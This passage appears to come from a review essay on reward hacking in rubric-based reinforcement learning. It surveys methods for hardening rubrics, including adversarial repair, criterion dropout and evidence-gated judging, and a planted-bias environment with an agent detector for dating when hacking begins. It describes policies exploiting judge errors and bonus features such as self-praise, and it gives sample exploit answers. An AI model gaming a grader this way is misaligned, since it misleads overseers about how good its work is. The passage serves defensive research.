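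Examples of good answers may not reveal how a policy could exploit a rubric. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore have a language model try to write answers that meet every criterion but contain a serious defect. One judge checks that the answer gets full marks, and a separate quality judge checks that the defect is real and serious. Another model then revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the defective answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact. The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted revision.

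In one example, the rubric checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France. The attacking answer names Paris but places it in Asia, and the repair adds a criterion that checks for that error. Other repairs make a vague criterion more exact, so the judge gives less undeserved credit.

Rubric accuracy was measured as how often the better answer in a pair with a known preference received the higher score. Averaged over nine sets of pairs, rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question were 70.1 per cent accurate, compared with 74.0 per cent for the method from *Chasing the Tail* and 77.1 per cent for RubricArmor. Accuracy was 72.8 per cent when the model still wrote test answers but did not try to exploit the rubric, so the attempts to exploit it seem to matter. Policies trained on RubricArmor's rubrics also did best in 13 of 15 comparisons.

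These results support testing rubrics in advance, but a repair may cover only the defect that the attack used, and seven rounds are not enough to cover every false claim a policy might make. For example, if the attacker recommends butter for a burn, the repaired rubric may forbid butter and still allow toothpaste.

### Leaving out a random part of the list

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) keep the wording of the rubric but vary which criteria count. At each training step, they remove a random share $f$ of the criteria for each prompt, always keeping at least three. They score all 16 answers to the prompt on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them fairly. The selection changes the next time the prompt appears. A policy that opens every answer with a tidy summary to satisfy a criterion about organisation therefore earns credit for the summary only some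 of the time.

On average, this does not change what the reward favours. Let $u$ be an answer's lead over its group in weighted points, and let $\delta_k$ be its lead on criterion $k$ alone. If each criterion drops out independently with probability $f$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[u] = (1-f)\,u_{\text{full}}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[u] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

Suppose one answer leads by 4 points on a single criterion and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. With $f = 0.5$, both have an average lead of 2 points. The standard deviation is 2 for the first answer and 1 for the second, so the reward for the narrow advantage varies more. The researchers offer this as an intuition for why the method might work and do not claim to have shown it.

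Like reweighting, dropout cannot directly add a missing quality to the reward, because the burn answers with and without butter still tie whichever of the four original criteria are used.

The experiments used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, the much more expensive Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded the policy's answers to separate medical and science questions. With the ordinary rubric, the medical score Claude gave the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave it kept rising to 72 per cent. The table shows the scores Claude gave, averaged over steps 400 to 600.

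| Policy size and field | Ordinary rubric | About 30% left out | About 50% left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. In science, the largest policy's score fell 21.5 points from its peak under the ordinary rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria left out. The share of criteria that the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, credited but Claude rejected was also lower with dropout, at 29.5 per cent compared with 37.3 per cent. The judge was no better at grading, so the policy had apparently learned to exploit its errors less.

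The medical gains could be due to chance. Yang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter policy twice with half the medical criteria left out. One run scored 26.2, the figure in the table, and the other scored 23.1, below the 23.2 from training with the ordinary rubric. The science gains are larger, but each comes from a single run.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method because the policy can still earn credit from one when the other is absent. If three criteria express the same requirement and each is dropped half the time, all three are absent only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore group criteria with similar wording and drop each group together. This raised Claude's scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, although the 2.8-point gain depends on a comparison with the weaker of the two medical runs. Grouping by wording would miss criteria that are worded differently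 but receive the same verdict because of a halo effect.

Claude graded with the benchmarks' own criteria, none of which overlap with the training criteria, so the gains extend beyond the list used in training. The largest policy met 44.0 per cent of the criteria on awareness of the user's context, up from 31.3 per cent, but the 4-billion-parameter policy improved by only half a point. Claude still checked answers against a list, and the researchers did not compare whole answers without one. A false claim that no criterion covers could leave both the training and benchmark scores unchanged. In these measurements, dropout mainly makes an existing list harder to exploit.

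### Requiring evidence for each credit

*MetaRubric* revises criteria during training mainly to reduce judge error. It measures this error by taking 1,000 answers that had received credit and deleting everything that satisfied the relevant criterion. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0 per cent of the cases where it had credited the full answer, and GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8 per cent. Deleting only generic statements preserved 93.1 and 95.0 per cent of the credit, respectively, so the required content affected the verdict much less than it should have.

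Under the new method, the judge gives each criterion three scores: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether that content is supported. The criterion earns the lowest of the three. The rubric changes between training stages. Groups of criteria that the policy fails more often than average gain weight, within limits that keep minor criteria below essential ones. A language model also uses the policy's answers to find unclear wording, and might change "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". The researchers accept a revision only if it improves agreement with reference judgements on separate cases and passes a check that the criterion's meaning has not changed.

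This check prevents the policy's bad habits from shaping the rubric, but it also means that a revision cannot add a new requirement. Protection for omitted qualities comes instead from two scores for the whole answer. If $S$ is the score on the criteria, $U$ is how well the evidence supports the answer's claims overall, and $Q$ is the lowest of its scores for relevance, coherence and concision, the rubric part of the reward is

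$$R = \min(S, U)\,\frac{1+Q}{2}$$

Suppose the burn answer scores 0.76 on its criteria and 0.8 for $Q$. If the judge detects the butter and sets $U$ at 0.5, the reward is 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45. Removing the butter might raise $U$ to 0.9 and the reward to 0.76 × 0.9, or 0.68. The rubric stays the same, and the protection works only if the judge detects the false claim.

*MetaRubric* reports gains over GRPO with a fixed judge of 6.0 to 20.4 points on PubMedQA, a test of questions about medical research, and 2.5 to 3.2 points on HealthBench-Hard. The complete method also trains on altered versions of each prompt and rewards answers from which a small model can recover key facts, so these figures do not show how much revising the criteria contributed.

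### Planting a bias to date the onset of hacking

Developers would benefit from knowing when a policy starts to exploit its reward, but in ordinary training nobody knows the true starting point. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes CHERRL, an environment where it can be identified. CHERRL adds 0.5 to the ordinary rubric score whenever an answer contains a chosen feature, such as self-praise, a blessing, particular words or a set format. The researchers track the ordinary score and the bonus separately. They define the onset as the first step at which both the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature pass set thresholds. Because the thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, they try 12 pairs and use the most common onset step.

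Qwen3-4B was trained with each of the four features on two tasks, instruction following (VerInstruct) and medical questions (HealthBench). The model exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs. The odds ratio in the table compares how often the feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers.

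| Task and feature | Odds ratio | Onset (range) | Detector's date |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, blessings | 1.02 | 68 (68–79) | 75 |
| HealthBench, particular words | 0.91 | 91 (91–95) | 86 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 (460–466) | 454 |
| VerInstruct, particular words | 1.09 | 116 (115–161) | 132 |
| VerInstruct, set format | 0.86 | 301 (301–443) | 383 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 (478–492) | 482 |

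Within each task, the policy learned to use a feature sooner if good answers already tended to contain it. It took more than 450 steps to learn self-praise, so a developer who checked only early in training would have missed it. Self-praise also did the most damage. On HealthBench, the policy scored 36.1 when trained with the bonus for self-praise and 47.4 when trained without any bonus, while the base model scored 42.8.

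The detector is a language model agent that reads saved prompts, answers, total scores and rubrics, but not the separate bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, proposes a suspicious pattern, counts how often the pattern appears, and then narrows down when it began. Its best version dated four of the six onsets within the reference range and the other two 5 and 6 steps early. Simpler monitors that examined each step on its own missed three of the six.

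This is a strong result for estimating when a known kind of hacking began, though the range for the format run is 142 steps wide. Hacking occurred in all six test runs, so the test did not measure false alarms. Wang and colleagues also planted features that are easy to recognise in the text. Their ordinary score comes from a judge with a rubric, so it could miss a false claim that the rubric does not cover. CHERRL is therefore a better test of methods for finding judge error than of methods for finding omitted qualities.

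### Noticing a fault that nobody has listed

Every method that adds criteria depends on a person or a model detecting the fault first. A model that lacks the information that butter is bad for burns cannot write a useful criterion against recommending it. It may even reward a response for including butter as a helpful extra step.

Supporters of these methods can reply that comparing answers makes faults easier to notice, because the model only has to explain how two existing answers differ and nobody has to imagine every fault in advance. The CHERRL detector offers some support for this, since it found patterns over time that the step-by-step monitors missed. In Rezaei and colleagues' results, criteria from pairs also did better than criteria from single answers on most measures. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, criteria from pairs gave accuracies of 37.6 and 38.1 per cent,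 compared with 33.6 per cent for criteria from single answers. However, the single answers came from the base model, so o3-mini was not shown the current policy's new habits in that version, and the advantage may come from using current answers rather than from comparing them.

The choice of comparison policy also affects what a model can notice. Suppose a fault appears in a share $p$ of the current policy's answers and a share $q$ of the comparison policy's. The chance that at least one of eight independent pairs differs on the fault is

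$$1 - \bigl(1 - p(1-q) - q(1-p)\bigr)^8$$

If every current answer has the fault and none of the base model's answers do, all eight pairs show the difference. If the current answers are instead paired with those from the previous step, and 98 per cent of those already had the fault, the chance that at least one of the eight pairs shows a difference is only 15 per cent. Comparing with the previous step can therefore miss a habit that has become nearly universal. If a fault was there before training, such as butter in nearly every answer, comparing with the base model can miss it.

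Even when two answers differ, the model writing the criteria has to identify which one is right, and searching for evidence can help. Shao and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write fixed rubrics with and without search results, then trained a policy on each set for 500 steps. Training on the rubrics written without search lowered the HealthBench score from 37.5 to 34.8, while training on those based on search results raised it slightly, to 37.9.
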